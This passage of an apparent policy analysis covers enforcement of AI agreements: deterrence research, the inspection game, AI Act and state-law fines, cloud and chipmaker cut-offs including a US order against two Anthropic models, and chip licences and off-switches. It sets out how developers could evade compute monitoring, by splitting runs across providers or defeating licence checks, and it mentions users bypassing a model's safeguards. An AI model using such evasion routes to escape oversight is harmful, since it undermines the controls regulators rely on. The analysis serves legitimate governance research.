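Deterrence depends on the operator's own estimate of these chances. A secret sensor or a well-placed spy can raise the true chance of detection without deterring an operator that doesn't know about it. A verifier that advertised its methods would deter more but would also teach violators what to avoid.

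Delay also weakens a fine. In *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime and punishment, Nagin notes that paying a fine later is always advantageous, while the effect of swiftness is ambiguous for prison because some people would rather get it over with. For a company that discounts future money at 10% a year, a fine due in five years counts only 62% as much as the same fine today.

The gain in Becker's condition will also change over time. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models actors who compare the value of a dangerous AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once somebody has demonstrated the capability, better hardware and algorithms make it cheaper to reproduce, so it becomes worth acquiring for more actors. A penalty that deters today's few large developers could therefore become too small even if it stays the same.

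### Certainty and severity in studies of crime

Criminologists have compared the effects of likelier and harsher punishment for decades. According to NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary for lawmakers from the research agency of the US Department of Justice, the certainty of being caught deters far more than the punishment does. The evidence comes from studies such as these, all of them in Nagin's review:

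| What changed | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years or more in prison for a third serious offence, California | People with two qualifying convictions, and people tried for two but convicted of one | Arrest rates about 20% lower in the first group |
| Longer sentences for gun crimes, Richmond, Virginia | Adults with juveniles, and Richmond with similar cities | No apparent effect |
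| Adult courts and penalties from age 18, Florida | Offending just before and just after the birthday | Tiny fall, not statistically significant |
| Twice as many police patrols at crime hot spots | Randomly chosen hot spots with and without the extra patrols | 6% to 13% fewer calls about crime |
| More police in central Washington during terror alerts | Days with and without a high alert | Statistically significant fall in crime |
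| Threat of a short jail term for unpaid fines | Randomly assigned ways of collecting the fines | Substantially more people paid |

The economists Chalfin and McCrary also found, in *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), considerable evidence that crime responds to police, but much less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions. In a separate study of American cities from 1960 to 2010, they estimated that a 10% increase in police reduces crime, weighted by the harm it does, by about 5%.

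Severity can also deter. The Californian law, which threatened people with decades in prison, reduced arrests by a larger percentage than the extra patrols reduced calls. But the researchers who studied the law concluded that the cost of imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. The case for certainty is that its effects show up more consistently and that extra police cost less than long sentences.

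In Nagin's narrower version of the rule, the certainty of *apprehension* deters, and the severity of the legal consequence matters less. The chance of punishment is a product of several probabilities, as in the formula above, and almost all the evidence concerns the first, the chance of arrest. Research on policing doesn't show whether prison deters more when judges must impose it on everyone they convict.

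### Do these findings apply to a few firms and governments?

In every one of these studies, the police had prosecutors, courts and prisons behind them, so more patrols raised the chance of a real penalty, and arrest was itself unpleasant. An AI compliance check also raises the chance of detection, but the studies are not evidence that it would deter without a penalty behind it. The researchers in the experiment on unpaid fines called its result the "miracle of the cells", and Nagin takes the phrase as a reminder that detection has to lead to something distasteful. The penalty need not be harsh, since a short stay in jail was enough in that experiment.

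Arrest also has informal consequences, such as the loss of a job or the contempt of friends, which may be worse than the sentence. Similarly, customers, investors and employees might leave a developer that had secretly broken a safety rule, whether or not a regulator fined it. A government has less to fear from public reaction if Iklé was right that people around the world soon forget a violation.

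The evidence that severity has weak effects comes mostly from studies of increases in already long prison sentences. Nagin describes a curve in which crime falls steeply as sentences lengthen from zero and then levels off, so the first months of prison deter much more than the twentieth year. Penalties for AI violations are still near the start of that curve, so a government can't use this research to defend a token fine.

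The number of actors also matters. A handful of AI developers, each with lawyers and financial analysts, may well calculate expected penalties more carefully than a car thief does, and would then respond more to the size of the fine. But an agreement to prevent one particular kind of AI model fails if a single developer builds it, whereas preventing even a tenth of a city's burglaries is useful. Average effects across thousands of offenders are weak evidence of whether one government with a great deal at stake will comply.

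The type of offence could matter too. When German forces arrested the entire Danish police in September 1944, robberies rose sharply but fraud rose much less. According to Nagin's source, the robbery rate depends heavily on visible policing. A secret training run is more like fraud, since investigators would expose it through records rather than patrols. Most of the evidence on patrols therefore concerns crimes that are less relevant here.

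### The inspection game

Becker's condition treats the chance of punishment as independent of what people do. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, objects that police, unlike the weather, react to drivers. If everyone obeys the speed limit, the police have little reason to watch the road, and once they leave, drivers speed again. Tsebelis therefore analyses the problem as a game between two players who each respond to the other.

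In Rauhut and Junker's simple version, an operator gains g from a violation and pays a penalty F if the inspector checks. A check costs the inspector k, and catching a violation is worth r. F exceeds g, and r exceeds k.

| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Operator violates | Operator: g − F; inspector: r − k | Operator: g; inspector: 0 |
| Operator complies | Operator: 0; inspector: −k | Operator: 0; inspector: 0 |

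No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If the operator always complies, the inspector saves money by not checking, and if the inspector never checks, the operator violates. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone, each player therefore chooses at random, with probabilities that make the other player's two options equally good.

The operator is indifferent between violating and complying when the gain from violating equals the expected penalty, g = cF, where c is the share of cases the inspector checks. So c = g/F. The inspector is indifferent between checking and not checking when the expected reward from a check equals its cost, sr = k, where s is the share of cases in which the operator violates. So s = k/r.

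The penalty F does not appear in the second formula. With g = 5, F = 20, k = 1 and r = 10, the inspector checks 25% of the time and the operator violates 10% of the time. If a legislature doubles the penalty to 40, the inspector checks 12.5% of the time, and the operator still violates 10% of the time. Rewarding compliance also reduces inspections without reducing violations. Tsebelis concludes that a government has to change the inspector's incentives to reduce violations. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this pattern, in which each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour, the strategic incentive effect.

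The penalty does matter if it is smaller than the gain from violating. In Tsebelis's model, the operator then violates every time and nobody penalises it. Tsebelis applies both cases to regulated companies and to economic sanctions between states. He notes that scholars mostly agree that sanctions don't work, yet governments impose them more and more often.

The result is fairly robust mathematically. Tsebelis (1993) reached it again in *Penalty and Crime* with players who are uncertain about each other's payoffs and with more than two choices for each side. Even players who simply switch to whatever worked better last time reach the same equilibrium, but this takes many rounds, and an AI agreement might see only a few violations in its lifetime.

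People follow the theory only in part. Rauhut and Junker had 196 participants at the University of Leipzig earn money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another over 30 rounds, and the other half could pay to inspect them. A theft gained the thief 5 points, and the penalty was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the others. In theory, the harsher penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left thefts at 50%. Inspections fell by less than predicted, and thefts also fell. Rauhut and Junker attribute this to participants not fully anticipating how their opponents would adjust. Large companies and intelligence agencies may anticipate better than the participants did, but nobody has run the experiment on them.

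A stronger reason for doubt is that the game lets the inspector check less often. An agreement could fix the number of checks in advance, as in Shavit's sampling scheme, or have chips report automatically. If the fixed rate is higher than g/F, a rational operator never violates the agreement. A larger F then helps by allowing a lower rate, and fewer checks expose fewer of the developer's secrets. Maintaining the fixed rate is politically difficult, because an inspectorate that finds nothing for years will have to defend its budget against people who conclude that it is unnecessary.

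### Cheap checks and costly penalties

The inspection game is a strong argument for cryptographic verification. Violations occur at the rate k/r, so they almost disappear if the cost of checking, k, falls close to zero. Lowering that cost from 1 to 0.01 would reduce the operator's violation rate in the example from 10% to 0.1%.

That holds only if a penalty follows whenever the inspector catches someone. Tsebelis uses the single word "enforce" for checking and punishing together, which fits a traffic officer who writes a ticket on the spot. Between states, the two are separate decisions. Suppose that punishing a violator brings the punisher a benefit b, perhaps because it deters the next violator, and costs it h in lost trade, retaliation or military risk. Catching a violation is then worth b − h, and the violation rate becomes

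s = k / (b − h).

With b set at 10, the rates are as follows.

| Cost of punishing (h) | Violations when a check costs 1 | Violations when a check costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 9.5 | Always | 2% |
| 11 | Always | Always |

Cheap checks can make up for expensive punishment, up to a point. In the third row, an inspector with expensive checks gives up, while one with cheap checks still keeps violations at 2%. But once punishing would leave the punisher worse off, it will not act on the violations it finds. The operator knows this and violates every time, however good the checks are.

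China's refusal to accept sanctions on North Korea in 1993 and 1994 seems to fit the last row, since it feared the consequences of pressure more than it valued the rule. The parties to an AI agreement could try to avoid that situation by lowering h. They might agree on the penalty before anyone knows who will face it, or have each developer pay a large deposit that it loses after a finding. Keeping a deposit costs a government much less than starting a trade war. The parties could also raise b by treating each violation as a test of whether the next one will go unpunished, but this works only if governments care about the long run.

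Research on compute governance has dealt more with detection than with penalties. Ansari draws on *Strategies and Detection Gaps in a Game-Theoretic Model of Compute Governance*, a 2025 RAND study by Moon, Vedula and colleagues, mainly for ways to detect AI training. Signs of training include long, steady power use and a high share of multiply-accumulate operations, the basic arithmetic of neural networks, among the instructions a chip carries out. Moon and colleagues also observe that cloud companies can check customers' identities and intentions without any compute threshold.

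Ansari cautions that software that classifies the work on a computing cluster has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but only where nobody was trying to disguise it, and that a customer can split a run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the whole. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* is more hopeful about splitting. It proposes a method that caught the evasion strategies its analysis considered, given realistic assumptions about what cloud companies can observe. If the method holds up in practice, it raises d and lowers k but leaves the cost of punishing the same.

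### The penalties in current AI laws

Becker's condition depends on F, and a few governments have now set a value for it in law. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company that refuses to hand over documents or to let the Commission evaluate its model faces the same maximum fine.

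For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, or about eleven days' turnover. If the chance of punishment is 15%, the expected fine is €90 million, or less than two days' turnover. Deterring a violation worth €600 million to the company would then require a maximum fine of about €4 billion, a fifth of its turnover.

A lead over rivals would be worth €600 million, the largest possible fine, if it brought in an extra €2 billion in sales at a profit margin of 30%. If investors valued the company at ten times its turnover, a lead that raised this valuation by 1% would give its owners €2 billion, more than three times the fine. These figures are assumptions, not forecasts, but they are modest for an industry in which companies compete to release the best model. On these assumptions, the fine alone would not deter a developer that expected a real lead from breaking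 the rule, even if detection were certain.

American states have set much lower limits. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in 26 minutes. It would take hundreds of violations for the penalties to approach the European cap.

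The comparison is somewhat unfair to these laws, because none of them bans large training runs. They mostly require developers to publish safety policies, assess risks and report serious incidents. Breaking such a rule spares a company some paperwork, embarrassment or delay, but rarely puts it ahead of its competitors. A million-dollar fine and the publicity of a lawsuit may be enough to make a company file a report on time. The same fines would be too small for a rule that limited how powerful a model a company may train, because the company would gain far more by breaking it.

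These penalties are also almost untested. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models before 2 August 2026, and before fining a company it must send its preliminary findings and hear the reply. California's law is less than a year old, and New York's has not yet taken effect. A developer therefore has no record from which to estimate its chance of paying a fine, and could reasonably assume that the chance is low.

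The AI Act also lets the Commission require a provider to restrict its model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it, which is a heavier threat than the fine. If the company with €20 billion in turnover earned a fifth of that in the EU, a year's exclusion would cost it €4 billion in sales, more than six times the maximum fine. But the European businesses that use the model would lose it too. The more of them depend on it, the more the penalty harms the EU itself, and the less reason the developer has to believe that the Commission would impose it.

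## Can cloud providers and chip suppliers carry out the penalty?

A government could cut off the computing power a developer needs instead of shutting the developer out of its market. It would usually have to act through private companies, since they run most of the data centres and make the chips. These companies can act without a vote of the UN Security Council. A cloud provider, which rents out computing power, can close a customer's account in minutes, and a chipmaker can refuse to sell, repair or update its products.

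### What a cloud provider could do

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, borrowed the legal requirement that banks identify their customers. They proposed that the US government set a compute threshold and update it as the technology changes. Cloud companies would keep records on customers above the threshold and report the high-risk ones. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, described the provider as a possible enforcer as well as a record keeper.

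The provider would first verify the customer's identity, including who owns and runs the company. It would then check whether the customer was training a large model, which it can probably infer from the hardware usage data it already collects. If the customer had broken a rule, the provider could refuse it more chips, slow down its work, switch off the suspicious job or close the account. A regulator could also forbid providers from renting out enough compute for a large run until the customer showed that it had declared the run.

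Providers already count chip-hours for billing, and these counts can be used to calculate an upper limit on how much a customer has computed. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so a customer needs at least 2.8 million chip-hours to reach the example threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, which is more realistic for a large run, it needs about 6.9 million. Ansari describes a version of Egan and Heim's scheme in which the provider sets warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold and never looks at the customer's data or code. A warning at half the lower figure would go off after a customer had used 10,000 chips for about six days. At 40% of peak speed, the run would take about four weeks, leaving time to ask questions before it ends.

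Heim and colleagues rate closing an account as highly feasible, since providers do it routinely. They judged in 2024 that a provider could not yet block one particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. The penalty that works today is therefore closing the whole account, which also cuts off a developer's users if the developer trains its models and serves its users through that account.

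A provider doesn't have to decide by itself whether a customer is guilty. Heim and colleagues want to keep verification and enforcement separate, so that a provider can act on evidence from elsewhere, such as the police. After a failed proof, a regulator could investigate and make the finding, and the provider would only have to carry out the suspension.

### Know-your-customer rules in law

The United States worked briefly on such a scheme. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. The department proposed detailed rules in early 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order a year later. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required operators of large computing clusters to verify their customers' identities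 and be able to shut down a customer's models.

The EU's AI Act and the newer Californian and New York laws place their main duties on the developers of large models, not on the companies that rent them chips. A cloud provider that suspended a developer after a failed proof would therefore have to rely on its contract with that developer, or on sanctions and export law written for other purposes.

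### What a chip supplier could do

A chip supplier can refuse new sales, withhold repairs and spare parts, or stop providing firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. Companies have withheld service before. In October 2022, after the United States restricted American support for advanced Chinese chip factories, the toolmakers KLA and Lam Research pulled out staff who had been servicing machines at the Chinese memory maker YMTC.

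Refusal works slowly against a developer, because the chips it already owns keep running. Licences built into the chips would change that, but they are still a proposal. A developer with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days at 40% of peak speed without buying anything. If 2% of the chips broke each year and nobody repaired them, it would still have about 90,000 after five years. Old firmware also keeps working, although its security flaws go unpatched. The penalty hurts later, when rivals move to faster chips that the violator can't get.

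Suppliers rarely turn away a paying customer on their own initiative. Usually a government forces them to through export controls, which forbid selling certain goods abroad without a licence. The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. As Ansari points out, the controls rely on someone being able to check who uses a chip after the sale, detect shipments diverted through third countries, and stop a barred buyer from renting the same computing power. The controls provide no means of doing this.

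Smugglers have used the gap. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The wide range is evidence of how little is known about where chips go after they are sold. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, far fewer than the central estimate for 2024.

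Renting chips through the cloud is easier than smuggling them. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that industry has widely relied on these opinions. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the department clear power over remote access to controlled goods, was still pending in Congress at the end of June 2026.

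US policy on chip exports has become looser and less predictable. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule, which had extended export controls to much of the world. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of the H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. As of July 2026 it had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures cited by S&P Global (2026). It was also asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

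Looser export controls would make an AI agreement easier to enforce in one respect, because a supplier can punish only a buyer who would otherwise get the chips. If the United States refuses to sell China any advanced chips whatever China does, Chinese developers lose nothing further by breaking a rule.

### Four real cut-offs

No cloud provider is known to have suspended a developer over a failed compliance check. But technology companies have recently cut off, or reportedly cut off, other important customers.

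| Case | Legal basis | Speed | Chance to contest it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli military unit, September 2025 | Microsoft's terms of service | 50 days after the first press report | Discussion with Microsoft | Some services disabled |
| Nayara Energy, July 2025 | EU sanctions, as Microsoft interpreted them | 10 days after the sanctions | Indian court | Service back within two days |
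| Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, 2025 | US sanctions | Within about three months of the sanctions | Request to the US Treasury, or a lawsuit | Prosecutor changed email provider |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US export control law | Same day | Talks with the government; a customer's lawsuit | Order withdrawn after 18 days |

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) identifies the unit as Unit 8200. Microsoft had already examined broader complaints about its work for the Israeli military, with help from an outside firm, and found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft opened a new review on 15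 August and announced on 25 September that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Reviewers read Microsoft's own financial accounts, documents and messages rather than the customer's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. They found support for parts of The Guardian's story, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not get.

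A cloud provider policing AI training would often be in the same position. It could tell how much computing a customer bought but not what the customer did with it, and might have to wait for a leak. A compliance proof would help by giving the provider a reason to act without giving it access to the customer's data.

The cut-off was also narrow. Microsoft kept supplying the Israeli government with cybersecurity services, and human rights groups urged the company to go further. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the intercepted calls out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article, and that it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Still, a private company had acted against part of a state's military without an order from any court or government.

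### Sanctions at second hand

Nayara Energy, which owns about 8% of India's refining capacity, lost its Microsoft services because of a dispute between other governments. The EU sanctioned the company on 18 July 2025, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49.13% of it, according to WorldECR (2025). Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services on 28 July, according to Rediff (2025). Nayara objected to what it called Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the EU's rules, as S&P Global reported, and asked the Delhi High Court to restore the services, arguing that Microsoft had broken its contract.

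Microsoft restored Nayara's services on the morning of 30 July, before the hearing. The court then closed the case but allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred, so no court ruled on whether European sanctions entitled an American company to stop serving an Indian one in India. Nayara had a quick remedy because it could sue at home, in a country that does not enforce EU sanctions. Its other suppliers were harder to bring back. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that the refinery had to cut its output, partly because shipowners wanted to end their contracts.

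In the International Criminal Court case, even who enforced the penalty is disputed. Trump imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, on 6 February 2025. According to JusticeInfo, the Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider. Smith replied that Microsoft had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. His reply leaves open whether Microsoft cut off Khan's account, because a company can keep serving an organisation while one of its users loses an account.

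Microsoft's Hugh Milward gave a fuller account at a British parliamentary hearing in February 2026. According to the transcript, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026), he said the court itself had decided to end Khan's service, after discussions with Microsoft and the US government. When an MP said that Microsoft had to follow the sanctions and that Khan was cut off as a result, Milward answered "We did" and added that the court could switch its own users on and off.

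American law supplied the motive for the suspension, whoever carried it out. Opinio Juris' *Artificial Sanctions* (2025) explains that an American company that provides services to someone under these sanctions risks severe civil and criminal penalties. A government that can threaten the supplier doesn't need to order each suspension, because the supplier, or a customer afraid of losing the supplier, will probably do more than the law requires.

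### The American order against two AI models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign person use two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

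Officials apparently feared that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details, that the company had received only verbal evidence, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws.

According to Mayer Brown, the department relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the department to tell a company that it needs a licence when its goods might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Officials often use these private notices, called "is informed" letters, to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. But according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to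 the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the breadth of this letter was unprecedented, since it covered every foreigner in the world. The department also treated remote use of a model as an export, although its older opinions suggest otherwise.

The order ended through negotiation. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government.

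The legal routes were slower. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies, so a challenger has few other arguments. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem before the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that letters of this kind don't need other departments' approval.

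The order was a precaution rather than a penalty, because Anthropic had not broken any rule. It is still the best evidence of how quickly a government can make a company withdraw an AI system. It worked within hours, whereas UN sanctions on North Korea came years after the finding against that country. However, the United States was acting against a company on its own soil.

Better customer records might have made the cut-off narrower, but only up to a point. Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users, far more than the few large customers Egan and Heim had in mind. Many companies had also built the models into their software, so a foreign employee could use Fable 5 through an American firm's internal tool without dealing with Anthropic.

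### Developers that own their data centres or their providers' loyalty

Some of the largest developers don't rent their computing, which is the most obvious gap in cloud enforcement. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips in its own data centres, and Meta also runs large data centres. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to these companies, so that a developer could not avoid the duties by calling its computing internal. That would settle whether the duties apply, but the department responsible for cutting off the training run would answer to the same chief executive as the department that started it. A regulator would need a court order or the help of an outside supplier, such as a chipmaker or the electricity company.

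Developers that do rent often have close ties to their provider. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and OpenAI had promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon and Google have both invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which trains its models on their clouds. In the inspection game, the punisher stops punishing once it loses more by doing so than it gains. A provider that suspended its most important customer would lose the rent, damage its own investment and perhaps break its own products that depend on the customer's models. The law would have to make the provider lose even more by failing to act.

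Commercial ties can also make a provider too eager to act against a developer. According to Mayer Brown, press reports traced the order against Anthropic to warnings that an American company had given senior officials. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this to the committee, and insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it, but also sells competing models. Jassy's concern, if he raised it, may have been sincere, but an outsider can't tell. A system that relies on cloud companies to report violations would produce many such cases.

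### Moving, splitting and national protection

A customer can also hide the size of a run by splitting it among providers. If ten providers each handled an equal share of the example run's 6.9 million chip-hours, each would see about 690,000, half the level that triggers the first warning. In 2024 Heim and colleagues still assumed that the chips for a large run had to be in one place, which would make it hard to use all ten providers at once. But a customer could train at one provider for a few days, save the model's weights and continue at the next. To catch this, the providers would have to send comparable records to one body that adds them up, and that body would then know a good deal about every large developer's business.

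Suspension also comes too late once the training run is finished, because the developer can copy the weights elsewhere. If it publishes them, anyone with enough chips can run the model. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) suggests extending enforcement to distribution by requiring cloud companies and sites that host models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, to refuse foreign open models that have not passed American safety tests. This would make a forbidden model harder to find but would not affect anyone who already had a copy.

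Customers can also hide who they are. MacCarthy notes that American AI companies officially refuse Chinese users, yet Chinese researchers reach their models through intermediaries in other countries, and Chinese authorities have tolerated this practice. Identity checks work better on a customer that needs 10,000 chips for a month than on one with a chatbot subscription, but a shell company with a respectable address could still pass them.

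The hardest limit to overcome is that countries can protect their own developers. China has large cloud companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and no foreign regulator can make them suspend a Chinese developer. Since 2021, Chinese law has also let Chinese companies sue anyone who helps carry out foreign sanctions against them. A multinational provider could then face punishment in one country for serving a customer and in another for refusing.

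Each cut-off also encourages others to prepare for the next one. At the British hearing, the committee's chair worried that the United States could one day suspend cloud services on which British public bodies depend. Milward offered a version of Azure that can run disconnected for a time and promised to defend government customers in American courts. Cloud companies thus have a commercial reason to protect customers against the cut-offs that enforcement would require. MacCarthy expects the June 2026 order to have a similar effect, because other countries will be reluctant to give up Chinese models if American ones "might vanish overnight".

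### Independent enforcers or agents of the state?

One can read all this as spreading power beyond the state. Nobody can veto a company's refusal to serve a customer, and each provider can make its own judgement. A customer treated unfairly by one provider can go to another, so the freedom to switch that helps a cheater also protects the innocent. Heim and colleagues see a place for this independence, since providers could write safety conditions into their terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a law. Microsoft's action against the Israeli unit fits this reading well.

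The other cases are poor examples of decentralized enforcement. Enforcement is decentralized only if no enforcer can command the others, and a government can command the companies in its territory. American or European measures led to what happened to Nayara, Khan and Anthropic. Kessler told the committee that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's supposedly voluntary procedure for releasing new models. MacCarthy calls the result a de facto licensing regime. On this reading, the state has delegated its power to a few firms that owe the accused no hearing or explanation. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were making major policy in private letters to single companies instead of in rules that apply to everyone.

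More of the evidence supports the second reading, but there are only four cases, and reporters may notice political cut-offs more than ordinary ones. Governments can delegate enforcement to companies without making it arbitrary. They already require airlines to turn away certain passengers and banks to block illicit payments, under published rules. Anthropic objected to the order against it but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

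After a failed compliance proof, such a process might begin with the regulator sending its finding and reasons to the developer and the provider. The provider would suspend only training at first, so existing users would keep their service. The suspension would lapse after two weeks unless an independent tribunal confirmed it. In the example of the four-week run, the first warning comes on the sixth day, so a week-long inquiry would still leave time to stop the run about halfway through.

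The drawback of these safeguards is that if a provider may act only on a regulator's finding, it would speed up the state's enforcement but add no independent check on the state. Under such a rule, Microsoft could not have acted against the Israeli unit, because no regulator had made a finding.

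## Can AI chips enforce the rules themselves, and who would hold the keys?

Cloud providers can't suspend a developer that owns its data centres, and a supplier that refuses to sell more chips can't stop the ones it has already sold. Researchers have therefore proposed chips that would enforce rules wherever they are, either by stopping when a permission expires or by refusing forbidden computations. Enforcement would then no longer depend on finding a company willing to carry out the penalty, but whoever held the keys used to sign the permissions and rules would decide whose chips run.

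### Operating licences that expire

A government can't reliably switch off a distant chip by sending it a command, because the owner controls the chip's connections and can block the message. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the only dependable method is to make the chip require an operating licence that expires. The issuer can then punish the owner by not renewing the licence.

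*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) calls a RAND study the most comprehensive exploration of such mechanisms, which RAND proposed mainly to support American export controls. In RAND's version, called offline licensing, an authority signs a licence that limits how much the chip can be used. The owner loads the licence onto the chip, which checks the signature and counts its own operations. When the licence runs out, the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters that could be adapted for this, and that Intel sells a product that unlocks processor features in a similar way.

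A fall to 1% would still leave the owner of 100,000 H100s with the equivalent of 1,000. At 40% of peak speed, those could finish the example run of 10²⁵ FLOP in under ten months. With a valid licence, the whole fleet would need about three days, so a three-month licence would allow about 30 such runs. Refusing to renew it would punish the owner but would probably come too late to stop the run that prompted the refusal. A licence that limited the number of operations instead of the number of days would give the issuer more chances to step in.

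According to James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), firmware-based licensing would need chips that reject both altered firmware and older versions that lack the restriction. Owners could also save up licences and use them after the authority stopped issuing new ones. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose combining offline licences with fixed caps on computation, a chip registry and export controls, so that a pause in AI development would not depend on licences alone.

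### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

If a chip has only one licence check, an attacker who defeats it unlocks the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip, each of which checks for permission separately.

Each block starts with a usage allowance of zero when the chip powers on. It generates a 128-bit random number and sends it to the authority, probably through the chip's owner. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so the owner can't reuse the licence. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and, if the signature is valid, adds to its allowance. Each operation then uses one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its small part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing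 data, and the chip no longer computes correctly.

To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 is tight, because each block would also need protection against attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage.

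The signing key is a more attractive target than the chip. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences, and if every copy were destroyed, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring a quorum of k of n key holders to sign each licence. The design does not specify who those holders should be.

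One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences to sign each day. No government could review them individually, so its servers would sign automatically and officials would step in only when they wanted to stop somebody's chips.

### A processor that refuses forbidden computations

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), which would let chips check their own compliance with a changeable set of rules approved by several governments. In the later design by Petrie and colleagues, a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a simpler "guarantee processor". This processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction.

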